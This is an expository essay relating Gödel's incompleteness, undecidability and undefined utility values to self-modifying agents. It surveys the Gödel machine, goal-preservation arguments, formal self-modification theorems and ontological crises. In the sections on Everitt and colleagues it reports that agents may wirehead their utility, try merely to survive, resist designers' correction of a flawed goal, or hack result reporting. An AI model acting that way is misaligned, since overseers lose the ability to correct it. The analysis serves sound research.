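# Does Gödel's incompleteness limit agents that rewrite their own goals?

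## What incompleteness says, and four ways a value can be missing

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, and its utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A self-modifying agent can choose to rewrite its own program, including its utility function. In 1931, the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems, which concern sentences of arithmetic that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. Since the early 2000s, people who study self-modifying agents have asked whether these theorems also limit what such an agent can decide about its own future goals.

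Suppose an agent runs a pottery, and its current utility function, U0, scores a state of the world by the average capacity of the cups in it, which is total capacity divided by number of cups. The agent is considering a rewrite that would replace U0 with U1, which counts paperclips. The rewrite would lead to a world with a million paperclips and no cups. U1 gives that world a value of 1,000,000, but its U0 value is undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. The agent therefore can't evaluate the rewrite by comparing U0 values, although its successor, the agent that exists after the rewrite, could score the same world using U1.

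The cups and paperclips come from *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a forum post about an agent that makes cups and knows that on New Year's Eve its goal will change to making paperclips. No values are missing in that version. One commenter answers that, before the change, the agent has no interest in producing or preventing paperclips, so a paperclip adds zero, which is still a value the agent can use to compare its options. Another treats the arrangement as a single unchanging goal, cups until 2025 and paperclips from then on, which also gives every state a value. The pottery agent has a missing value only because its U0 divides by the number of cups, so it is undefined when there are none.

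Saying that the pottery agent "cannot compute" the value of the paperclip world, or that the value is "incalculable", can describe at least four different situations. Both phrases make it easy to bring in Gödel, but telling the situations apart requires an exact statement of what he proved.

### The two theorems

A formal system, in the sense the theorems require, is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a mechanical procedure can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. Logicians call such a system effectively axiomatised. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves the sentence or its negation.

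The remaining condition concerns strength. The usual minimum is Robinson arithmetic, or Q: seven axioms about zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds the principle of induction, by which whatever holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds of every number. With J. Barkley Rosser's improvement of 1936, and following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the two results run like this:

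- First theorem: if F is a consistent, effectively axiomatised system that contains Q, then the language of F has a sentence that F can neither prove nor refute.
- Second theorem: if F is a consistent, effectively axiomatised system that contains somewhat more arithmetic than Q (primitive recursive arithmetic, a system between Q and PA, is enough for the standard proofs), then F cannot prove Cons(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of F.

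A sentence is independent of F if F neither proves nor refutes it. F can be a system that isn't explicitly about numbers. Set theory qualifies because one can define numbers inside it and translate the axioms of Q into theorems about sets.

The first theorem fails if any one of its conditions is removed. An inconsistent system proves everything, so it is trivially complete. The collection of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no mechanical procedure can pick out its axioms. Some weaker theories are complete, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski's formulation of Euclidean geometry. Both are also decidable, meaning that an algorithm can tell which of their sentences are theorems. The theorems would not apply to an agent whose reasoning about its pottery needed only addition and comparison, but this exception probably wouldn't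 help an agent that has to reason about programs, including its own.

*On formally undecidable propositions of Principia Mathematica* (Gödel, 1931) shows how to build an independent sentence mechanically from a description of the system. In modern form, the construction goes as follows.

1. Give every symbol, formula and proof of F a code number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes one standard scheme among several; the essential requirement is that the coding be purely mechanical.
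2. "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is now a relation between numbers. A machine can check it, and F is strong enough to settle every particular instance of it. Write Prov(y) for "some number x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y".
3. A general lemma supplies, for any formula A(x), a sentence D such that F proves "D if and only if A holds of the code of D". Choose "not Prov" for A. The result is the Gödel sentence G, and F proves: G if and only if not Prov(code of G).
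4. Suppose F proves G. Then some number codes that proof, F can verify the fact, and so F proves Prov(code of G). By the equivalence in step 3, F also proves not-G, and F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G.
5. Suppose instead that F, still consistent, proves not-G. Then F proves that some number codes a proof of G. By step 4 no number does, and F can confirm this of 0, of 1, of 2, and so on for each number separately. F would prove that an example exists while refuting every candidate. Gödel excluded such systems by an extra assumption; Rosser found a slightly different sentence for which plain consistency is enough.

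If F is consistent, G is also true, because it is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of G, and by step 4 no number does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises some caution with the popular reading of G as "I am not provable", since the lemma in step 3 guarantees only that G and the claim about its code have the same truth value, not the same meaning.

The second theorem comes from carrying out step 4 inside F. Step 4 is reasoning about numbers, so an F with enough arithmetic can prove "if Cons(F), then G". If F could also prove Cons(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. The theorem needs conditions on how Prov behaves, because with the artificial notion of proof that Rosser used for his own sentence, F does prove something that looks like its own consistency. Löb's theorem, a close relative of this result, becomes important when an agent has to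 trust its successor's proofs.

### Unprovable in which system?

Both theorems concern provability in a particular system. G is unprovable in F, but if someone adds G to F as a new axiom, the larger system proves it in one line. The larger system then has a Gödel sentence of its own, and so does every consistent extension whose axioms a machine can still recognise, so adding axioms in this way never produces a complete system. The first theorem therefore gives a different sentence for each system, unprovable in that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that Gödel showed that some truths cannot be proved at all. *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*, another forum post, is an example, citing the theorems, along with a separate puzzle about knowability, for the possibility of "truths that are unknowable".

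Reuben Goodstein's 1944 theorem is a good example of how a stronger system helps. It concerns sequences that start with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. To get the next term, we replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in the same way using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps climbing for an extremely long time. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, using methods that go beyond PA. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove the theorem, so a reasoner confined to PA cannot establish it, although one using ordinary set theory can.

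This relativity is only partly reassuring. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are more than enough for ordinary mathematics, but there are arithmetical truths that even ZFC cannot prove. Proving them would take principles that mathematicians do not currently take for granted. Independence also does not guarantee that there is a truth for a stronger system to prove. The continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of ZFC, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no indication whether it is true, false or without a truth value. Gödel sentences and Goodstein's theorem are less troubling because they have definite answers that a particular set of axioms fails to prove.

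### Halting, and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and any input and correctly determines whether the program eventually stops. No such algorithm exists, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936–37, though the name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s. If there were such an algorithm, H, we could write a program g that runs H on g itself and then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", g loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", g stops. H is wrong about g in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

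That argument involves no axioms, which is its main difference from incompleteness. Gödel's first theorem is about a single sentence and a given system of axioms, while the halting problem is about an infinite family of questions and the lack of one method for answering them all. For any single program, a correct algorithm trivially exists, because either always printing "stops" or always printing "runs forever" gives the right answer. Logicians use the word "undecidable" both for a single sentence relative to a system of axioms and for an infinite family of questions.

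The two results are still closely related. Suppose an effectively axiomatised system proved only truths about programs and settled every halting question. We could then solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until the answer for a given program appeared. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, every effectively axiomatised system that proves only truths about programs must leave open whether some program halts. If the system contains Q, that program must run forever, because the record of a halting program's run amounts to a proof that it halts.

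Henry Gordon Rice generalised the halting result in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Computes the same utility function as mine" is one example. For any program p, we can build a new program that first runs p and then computes U0. The new program computes U0 if p halts and computes nothing otherwise, so a perfect test for "computes U0" would solve the halting problem. The pottery agent therefore has no test that works on every possible successor program. It can still check particular programs, or consider only those that come with a proof or are written in a restricted form that makes checking easy.

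### Total and partial functions

A function is total on a set of inputs if it gives an output for every input in the set. It is partial if it may give no output for some of them. The reciprocal 1/x is partial on the real numbers because it has no output at 0. The pottery agent's U0 is partial on the set of all world states because it has outputs only for states with at least one cup, while the count of paperclips is total. Programs also compute partial functions, because the function has no output for any input on which the program loops forever.

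One can always make a partial function total by stipulating the missing values. For U0, the added rule could be "cupless worlds score 0" or "cupless worlds score minus 100". These two rules lead to different decisions, and nothing in the original U0 favours either, so the choice is up to whoever adds the rule.

Stipulating the missing values of a function can produce one that no program can compute. Number all programs, and let f be the function that takes a number i, runs program i on the input i, and adds 1 to the output if the program stops. A program can compute f wherever f has a value. Now suppose some program, number k, computed a total function that agrees with f wherever f is defined. Program k would stop on the input k, and by the definition of f its output would have to be 1 greater than itself. So no program can fill all the gaps in f. A program can fill the gap in U0, because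 the agent can detect it by counting the cups and finding none.

### Undefined, uncomputable, unprovable, infeasible

The pottery agent's averaging U0 assigns no number to the paperclip world, so the value is undefined. Neither more computing time nor better axioms would produce one. The agent's existing axioms may even be enough to prove that no value exists. The relation "U0 gives state s the value v" holds when s contains at least one cup and v times the number of cups equals their total capacity. Since the paperclip world contains no cups, a modest amount of arithmetic proves that no v stands in this relation to it.

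The other cases use the same agent with a different U0. Each state now contains one kiln controlled by one program, and U0 assigns the state 1 if the kiln burns forever and 0 if the program ever shuts it down. Every program either shuts down its kiln eventually or never does, so every state has exactly one of the two values.

If the controllers can be any programs, with unlimited memory, the agent faces uncomputable values. The function assigns a number to each of the states in question, but no algorithm returns the right number for all of them, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Uncomputability applies to the whole family of states, so the agent may still find the answer easily for one particular state, such as one where the controller consists of a single instruction to shut down. The agent's method of choosing can also be uncomputable, whatever its utility function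 is. The essay *General purpose intelligence* notes that this is true of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a best possible utility maximiser, but says that computable variants have comparable efficiency.

Let F be the agent's own system of axioms. Suppose that in a single state, the kiln's controller goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, checking whether each is the code of a proof in F that 0 = 1, and shuts the kiln down if it finds one. If F is consistent, the controller never finds such a proof, so the kiln burns forever and U0 of this state is 1. But the sentence "this kiln burns forever" amounts to Cons(F), so by the second theorem the agent cannot prove in F that the value is 1. Nor can it prove that the value is 0, provided that F proves no false sentences about which programs stop. The state therefore has an unprovable value, one that exists but that the agent's axioms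 do not settle. An agent with the same utility function and one more axiom, Cons(F), could derive the value in a few lines. The value is also trivially computable, as any single number is, because a program that prints "1" returns it, but the original agent cannot prove in F that this program is right.

The infeasible value, which can be computed in principle but not with the agent's time and memory, is the most familiar of the four in practice. Suppose each controller has a fixed memory of a million bits and no other state. Such a machine has at most 2 to the power 1,000,000 configurations, so it must either stop or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats itself forever. The halting problem for these machines can be solved by running the machine until it stops or repeats a configuration. Every value is therefore computable, and ordinary arithmetic can prove it too. But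 the number of configurations has about 301,000 digits, and no agent has time for a run that long. Some controllers allow shortcuts, as many real programs do, but no known general method makes the worst case feasible. Since any physical computer has finite memory, one could argue that "uncomputable" is strictly an idealisation for real agents and that the values they actually encounter are infeasible instead.

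These four can combine. Suppose U0 scores a state by the number that a certain program prints, and the program never prints anything because it is searching for a contradiction in F. The value is then undefined, but the agent, reasoning in F, cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving Cons(F). Gödel's theorem explains only why the proof is missing, not why the value is.

Of the four kinds of missing value, the incompleteness theorems directly concern the unprovable ones. The theorems of Turing and Rice cover uncomputable values, and infeasible values fall under the study of how much time and memory a computation takes. None of these results directly concerns undefined values, the kind the pottery agent originally faced.

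## The rule that the current utility function judges every rewrite, 2003 to 2016

The pottery agent ran into trouble because it tried to score both futures with its current utility function. The main formal accounts of self-modification from 2003 to 2016 use the same rule. An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself scores the expected results with its current utility function, even when the rewrite would replace that function. Researchers first built this rule into the design of a machine, then argued for it informally, and later proved theorems about agents that follow it. The utility functions in these accounts assigned a number to every possible outcome, so the pottery agent's trouble could not arise.

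### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer program that can rewrite any part of itself if it first proves that the rewrite is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, took the name from Gödel's self-referential sentences because the machine contains a formal system that can describe the machine's program.

The initial program has two parts. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs from a set of axioms, A. Some of the axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what computation costs, and which inputs count as reward. Others cover arithmetic, probability and whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be very little. A also contains the text of the initial program, which is possible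 without circularity because a program can print its own text. Finally, A contains the utility function, which in the typical case is the reward that the machine expects over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the complete state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each time step, T is the last step of the machine's life, and E is the expected value. Searching for proofs takes time the machine could use to earn reward, so this utility function already accounts for the reward lost to the search.

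A rewrite happens like this:

1. The searcher runs many small programs, each of which builds a proof line by line. The only instructions that can add a line to a proof are ones that insert an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observed fact about the machine's memory, so no invalid step can get in.
2. One of these programs also writes down a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls the switchprog. It can be any program at all.
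3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem". This is a statement that, at a specified time slightly in the future, u is higher if the machine switches to the switchprog than if it does not.
4. If so, and if enough time is left, the machine waits for the specified time and hands control to the switchprog, which may then overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

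Step 3 compares switching to the rewrite with continuing to run the current program, which goes on searching and may find better rewrites later. The value of not switching therefore includes whatever that search would still find, and the value of switching includes all the later rewrites that the new program would make. A proof of the target theorem shows that switching now is better than waiting. By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, the machine won't take a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would be better.

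This optimality is relative to the searcher and axioms the machine starts with. There may be a better rewrite that the current search would never reach. The theorem assumes only that A is consistent, but its conclusion seems to need A to be sound, meaning that everything A proves is true. For example, an axiom could overstate how often a lever gives a reward without contradicting anything else in A, and the machine could then prove that it should spend its life pressing the lever.

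The machine may also rewrite its utility function. Schmidhuber argues that it could not switch to a "bogus" one with unfounded promises of large rewards, because it would first have to prove that the switch is useful according to its present utility function, and such promises add nothing to that function's score.

### Improvements the machine cannot prove

Schmidhuber acknowledges the design's main limitation. Gödel's first theorem implies that a consistent A leaves some truths unproved, and these can include truths about which rewrites are improvements. Even with unlimited time and memory, the machine has to ignore an improvement that A cannot prove to be one. One can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem and so keeps its initial program for life. A machine with limited resources also has to ignore improvements whose proofs are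 too long for it to find.

Schmidhuber argues that this should not worry us, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. That argument is too quick, because a person who accepts a stronger axiom system than the machine's system A may be able to prove what the machine cannot. People also adopt many changes without proof, by trying them and seeing what happens. The machine can change its axioms, but it must first prove from the old ones that the change is useful, and Schmidhuber's example adds theorems that the old axioms already imply. In 2004, participants on a mailing list disagreed about whether such a machine could approve a rewrite of its own proof verifier.

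He has a better answer to the worry about Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a test that works on every program, but a machine with a limited life only has to deal with a limited number of events. The machine can also justify a rewrite without calculating the two utilities in the target theorem, which may be uncomputable or infeasible to compute, because it only has to prove which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment needed to install the change.

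Schmidhuber had earlier worked on systems that tested their modifications. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself and periodically undid any modifications that had not been followed by faster reward intake over the learner's life. The Gödel machine was supposed to replace slow trials with quicker proofs of their outcomes. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 and later systems returned to testing. Tests can support a rewrite that no available proof covers, though good results so far don't guarantee good results later. Tests also need a scoring rule, and the pottery agent's U0 could not score a trial that ended in a world without cups.

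### Why an agent would keep its goal

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its utility function, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent also pursue it. For example, an agent whose goal is to make cups has an instrumental reason to keep that goal, even if its utility function places no value on keeping it. A successor with a different goal would probably make fewer cups.

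Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned this conclusion into a proposition. In his framework, the agent takes an action and receives an observation at each step, and a history, h, is the list of all actions and observations so far. A utility function, u, gives every history a number between 0 and 1. A policy chooses the agent's next action and also the policy that will be in charge afterwards, so replacing itself is always one of its options. The value of leaving policy π in charge after history h is

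v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π chooses. The last term is an average over the observations that might follow, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later utility less weight. The best policy, π*, always chooses the action and next policy with the highest value.

Bill Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that π* always chooses itself as the next policy. If switching to a different policy after some history were strictly better, that policy would have to do strictly better than π* after some observation. But π* would choose the best available action and next policy after that observation, so no other policy could do strictly better.

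The proposition assumes that γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program, and that the agent only switches policy for a strict improvement. Without the last condition, the agent might switch to a different policy that was just as good. The formula also builds in the assumption that the same u applies at every step, whichever policy is in charge. Hibbard therefore proves what follows if the current utility function does all the scoring, but not that an agent has to work that way.

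### Would the new function approve?

Two commenters argued over this assumption in 2012, in a forum thread under a dialogue between the AI-safety writer Luke Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Pei Wang. One described a program whose utility function counts paperclips. The program evaluates a change that would make it value stored energy. It predicts that the change would eventually lead to 10^30 paperclips and 10^30 megajoules of stored energy, while staying as it is would lead to 10^32 paperclips. The current function gives no weight to energy, so the program keeps its goal.

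The other commenter accepted the arithmetic but thought it left out the new function's score. The current function gives the change a low score, but the new one would probably give it a high one. An agent that understood its own code completely could compare the utility functions available to it and adopt whichever gave it the most utility. The commenter suggested that humans don't do this because we can't inspect or rewrite ourselves well enough, and perhaps because keeping our goals is one of our goals.

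The reply was that such an agent is trying to maximise F0, which here means making paperclips, rather than to collect utility, and a high score from F1 does not help it make paperclips. It would be arbitrary to assume that the agent's real aim is to maximise whatever function is stored in a particular part of its memory. It would be just as arbitrary to assume that the agent would decide maximising is hard work and switch to caring about nothing.

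This reply is right about an agent whose aim is F0, but it doesn't rule out the other kind. A programmer could write an agent that looks up the stored function each time it scores a future, and such an agent would behave much as the second commenter expected. The disagreement was about which of the two designs they were discussing.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

Four years later, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, defined both designs formally and added a third. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also the utility function that it will have at the next step. The environment then returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. Let U0 be the utility function that the agent starts with, Uk the one it chooses at step k, and hk the record of actions and percepts up to and including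 step k. An agent at step 1 can then value its options in three ways:

- Hedonistic: E_same[ U1(h1) + γ·U2(h2) + γ²·U3(h3) + … ]
- Ignorant: E_same[ U0(h1) + γ·U0(h2) + γ²·U0(h3) + … ]
- Realistic: E_actual[ U0(h1) + γ·U0(h2) + γ²·U0(h3) + … ]

E_same is the expected value assuming the agent's current policy keeps choosing its actions, while E_actual accounts for the different actions a modified agent will take. The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then, similar to a later proposal to use whichever function is in force when an outcome arrives. The ignorant and realistic agents both score everything with U0, but only the realistic agent accounts for how a change of goal would affect its behaviour.

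Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They give no figures, so suppose that the agent plays one game per step, U0 is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that it wins 80% of its games while it is trying to win, and 10% after the switch, when it would have no reason to choose one move over another. It tries to win the first game whether or not it switches, because it chooses those moves before the new function takes effect.

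If it keeps U0, it expects 0.8 per game, and the discounted total is 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8 on all three valuations. The value of switching depends on the type of agent:

| Agent | Keeping U0 | Switching to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1.7 | Keeps U0 |

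A theorem covers each row. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal in every situation, because no other choice can score higher. Everitt and colleagues worry that in the worst case such an agent would try only to survive so that it keeps getting the perfect score. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to every possible self-modification, so it might damage itself by accident.

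The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. If its initial policy is optimal according to the realistic valuation, then after any sequence of percepts, the action it actually takes is as good by U0 as the one its initial policy would have taken. The proof goes forward one step at a time. An agent that is acting optimally now could go wrong later only by handing over to a policy that acts badly after some percept. Because the agent's beliefs give every percept a probability above zero, such a handover would have a strictly lower expected U0 value than staying with the initial policy, so the agent would not choose it.

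The theorem allows the text of the utility function to change. A realistic agent could replace U0 with a function that always returns half of U0, since this would not change its choices. Hibbard had shown only that a best policy can leave itself unchanged, given a special rule for ties. Everitt and colleagues show that every best policy is harmless in this sense, however it breaks ties.

"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by U0. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, because the agents maximise the same U0 that is used to measure their performance. If the designers made a mistake in U0, the agent would resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted its utility function to improve as it learned more about their wishes, it would have a reason to stop the learning. The theorem also does not settle whether the chess agent might hack the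 program that reports its game results, because that would change its percepts but not its utility function.

### Every history has a value

Everitt and colleagues define each utility function as a map from (Ǎ × E)* to the interval [0, 1]. Ǎ is the set of actions in the world, E is the set of percepts, and the star means every finite sequence of action–percept pairs, including the empty one. Each utility function is therefore total, meaning it assigns a value to every such sequence.

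The proof needs this because it compares the expected U0 values of two options, and both values have to exist. Suppose we put the pottery agent into the same framework. Each day's percept is a report on the cups in the world, and U0 is their average capacity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the report is that there are no cups, the average is undefined. The agent's beliefs give every percept a probability above zero, so this report could follow any action. An expected value is the sum of each possible utility times its probability, so if any of those utilities is undefined, the sum is too, however small the probability.

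The pottery agent therefore can't give an expected value to anything it might do, including making the rewrite or keeping U0 and continuing to make cups. An agent that couldn't modify itself would be stuck for the same reason.

The earlier accounts also rely on total functions. Schmidhuber's u gives a real number to every combination of machine state and environment state, so both sides of a target theorem always have a value. Hibbard's u gives a number to every finite history, but he expects designers to write utility functions in terms of things the agent has yet to learn about, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent then has to find something in its learned model of the world that matches "John Smith". If nothing does, Hibbard writes, the agent fails or keeps searching. The definition still requires a number for every history, but the designer's description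 no longer determines that number.

### Agents that optimise imperfectly

The theorem for realistic agents also assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same framework, including its total utility functions, and asked what happens if the agent's choices are only nearly the best. They considered an agent whose first choice may fall short of the best available value by up to a small amount, ε. If it can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as high as

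min( ε ÷ γ^(t−1), 1 ÷ (1 − γ) )

The second figure is the most utility any agent could obtain from that point, so in the worst case the agent loses everything.

The cause is discounting. With γ = 0.9 again and ε = 0.01, utility at step 51 has a weight of only about 0.005 from the point of view of step 1. The agent could therefore choose a successor that will be losing 1.9 units by step 51, and at step 1 this would count as a loss of only about 0.01. By step 67, the bound reaches its maximum of 10. If an agent couldn't modify itself and its policy was within 0.01 of the best after every history, it would still be within 0.01 at step 67.

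This bound describes the worst case, but Tětek and colleagues show that it is nearly exact, since some agents come within a factor of γ of it. If the designers really care that much less about later utility, the deterioration is not a problem, because the loss as seen from step 1 is never more than ε. The deterioration is serious if they care about the long run and introduced discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

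Errors in what the agent knows are less dangerous. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 for each history, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit doesn't grow with time. Limited errors in its beliefs or discount factor also cause a loss whose limit doesn't grow with time. Such an agent still makes the best choices given its slightly mistaken utility function, beliefs or discount factor, and has no reason to make itself worse. Setting ε to zero gives the result of Everitt and colleagues.

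### When the current function recommends a new one

An agent that follows the rule can still have a good reason to change its goal if other agents can see the change and will treat the agent differently as a result. Suppose U0 is now the number of cups the agent makes, so it has a value in every state. A supplier offers enough clay for 1,000 cups if the agent will later spend some time making tiles for the supplier, which would reduce the agent's output by 200 cups. The supplier can read the agent's program and sees that, once the clay has arrived, an agent with U0 will break its promise and make all 1,000 cups, so the supplier refuses to deliver. Without this clay, the agent can make only 300 cups.

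Now suppose the agent adopts U1, which counts cups but subtracts 500 for a broken promise. Once it has the clay, keeping the promise scores 800 and breaking it scores 500, so it will keep the promise. The supplier can see this and delivers. The rewrite leads to 800 cups instead of 300, so it is the better choice by U0.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, because their assumptions exclude it. Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts don't depend on the agent's self-modifications, but here the delivery of clay does depend on them. Omohundro had already allowed for such cases in 2008, when he noted that an agent might add to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this to its opponents to deter them from attacking. An agent much more powerful than everyone around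 it has less to gain from such changes. They also help little if other agents suspect that the change is fake, or that the agent has arranged to change back later.

After a change of this kind, U1 is the current utility function, so it scores the next proposal. Suppose the pottery agent has allied with a plate-maker, and both now count cups and plates equally. A stronger agent that they had not foreseen then demands that they adopt a function that counts plates and subtracts cups. If they refuse, there will be 100 cups and 100 plates, which U1 scores at 200. If they agree, there will be 1,000 plates and no cups, which U1 scores at 1,000. They agree, although the original U0 would have scored agreement at 0 and refusal at 100. The pottery agent could have protected itself by designing U1 to reject any later change that U0 would count as a loss, but the plate-maker might then have been less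 willing to trust it.

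## States without a value, and the argument from Gödel

The theorems about self-modification assume that the utility function gives a number to every history, so they don't cover an agent whose function leaves some histories without a value. The pottery agent's function had this gap because its formula divides by the number of cups. An agent can also start with a complete utility function and lose it by learning, if its improved model of the world no longer contains the things that the function scores.

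### When the model of the world changes

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this situation an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of its environment, including the states and objects in it. A programmer who writes a utility function by hand has to write it in terms of those states or objects. If the agent later adopts a better model, the function may have nothing to apply to. In that case, the agent can't plan towards its goal until it has a version of the function that fits the new model.

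Peter de Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so every arrangement of moving atoms has a utility. The agent then learns quantum physics. Atoms aren't basic objects in the new model and may not appear in it at all, so it is no longer obvious what utility a given state should have.

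A designer can avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's observations, because the set of possible observations stays the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI does this by maximising the signal in a reward channel. The utility functions of Everitt and colleagues, which score sequences of actions and percepts, also avoid the problem. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may find a way to manipulate it.

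He proposes translating the utility function instead. Let O0 be the old model, O1 the new one, and U a utility function on the states of O0. If φ is a map that takes each state of O1 to a state of O0, the agent can score a new state s by translating it back:

U_new(s) = U(φ(s))

The map can also be uncertain, giving each new state probabilities over old states. The agent then averages the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

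To find φ, de Blanc considers only models with a finite number of hidden states. In these models, each action moves the world from one hidden state to another with certain probabilities, and the hidden state determines how likely each observation is. He looks for φ together with a map in the opposite direction, from O0 to O1, and wants the pair to meet two conditions:

- If we translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same prediction as if we had stayed in the first model.
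- A state and its translation should make nearly the same observations likely.

Both conditions apply in both directions. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and chooses the two maps that minimize the total. This method does not use the names of the states.

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand in the one at the right end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. He ran a search ten times, each time improving random maps in small steps. The best φ matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It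 split the middle square almost equally between the old second and third squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

The result is less obvious with a different goal. If the agent had originally wanted to stand in the second square from the left, the same φ would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square a utility of 0.503. One could object that the middle square should score 0, or that all squares away from the ends are equally good. The old goal doesn't settle the matter, and the figure of 0.503 comes from the translation method.

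De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations stay the same. In practice, he would have the programmer write a utility function for one model and have a procedure translate it to all the others before the agent starts running. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, and discoveries would only change which part it used.

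### Souls, averages and infinite sums

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark used the same problem in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) to question whether an advanced AI would keep its goals. By friendly AI he means a superintelligent system designed to safeguard humanity and its values. According to the usual argument, such a system has an incentive to keep its present goals and to improve its abilities, which includes building a better model of the world. Tegmark thinks these incentives can conflict, because the system may learn from a better model that its old goals are "misguided, meaningless or even undefined".

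He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Later it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls.

Whether this goal is undefined depends on how the programmer wrote it. If U0 is the number of souls in heaven, every world without souls scores 0, so U0 is defined but gives the agent no reason to choose one such world over another. If U0 is the souls' average happiness, it is undefined in those worlds because it divides zero by zero, as the pottery agent's function did.

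An early reply to Tegmark's essay pointed out that the soul-counting agent might not become indifferent. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.001 to the existence of souls that its science has missed, and building a church would send 20 more of them to heaven if they exist. Building the church has an expected gain of 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, while doing nothing gains 0, so the agent will go on building churches for souls that it is almost sure don't exist. Its utility function hasn't changed and still gives every state a value, though its behaviour may look absurd to us. The averaging agent, however, has a probability of 0.999 of being in a world to which its utility function assigns no value, which leaves the expected value of every action undefined.

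Tegmark also compares the AI's goal to the "goal" of human genes, which is to have as many descendants as possible. People came to understand that goal and now defeat it with contraceptives, so an AI that understood itself might likewise defeat the goal we gave it. The early reply rightly answers that natural selection gave people a desire for sex, among other things, but never the goal of having as many descendants as possible. People who use contraceptives are acting on their own desires. The comparison is a good warning that designers can intend one goal and program another, but it doesn't show that an agent would abandon the goal it actually has.

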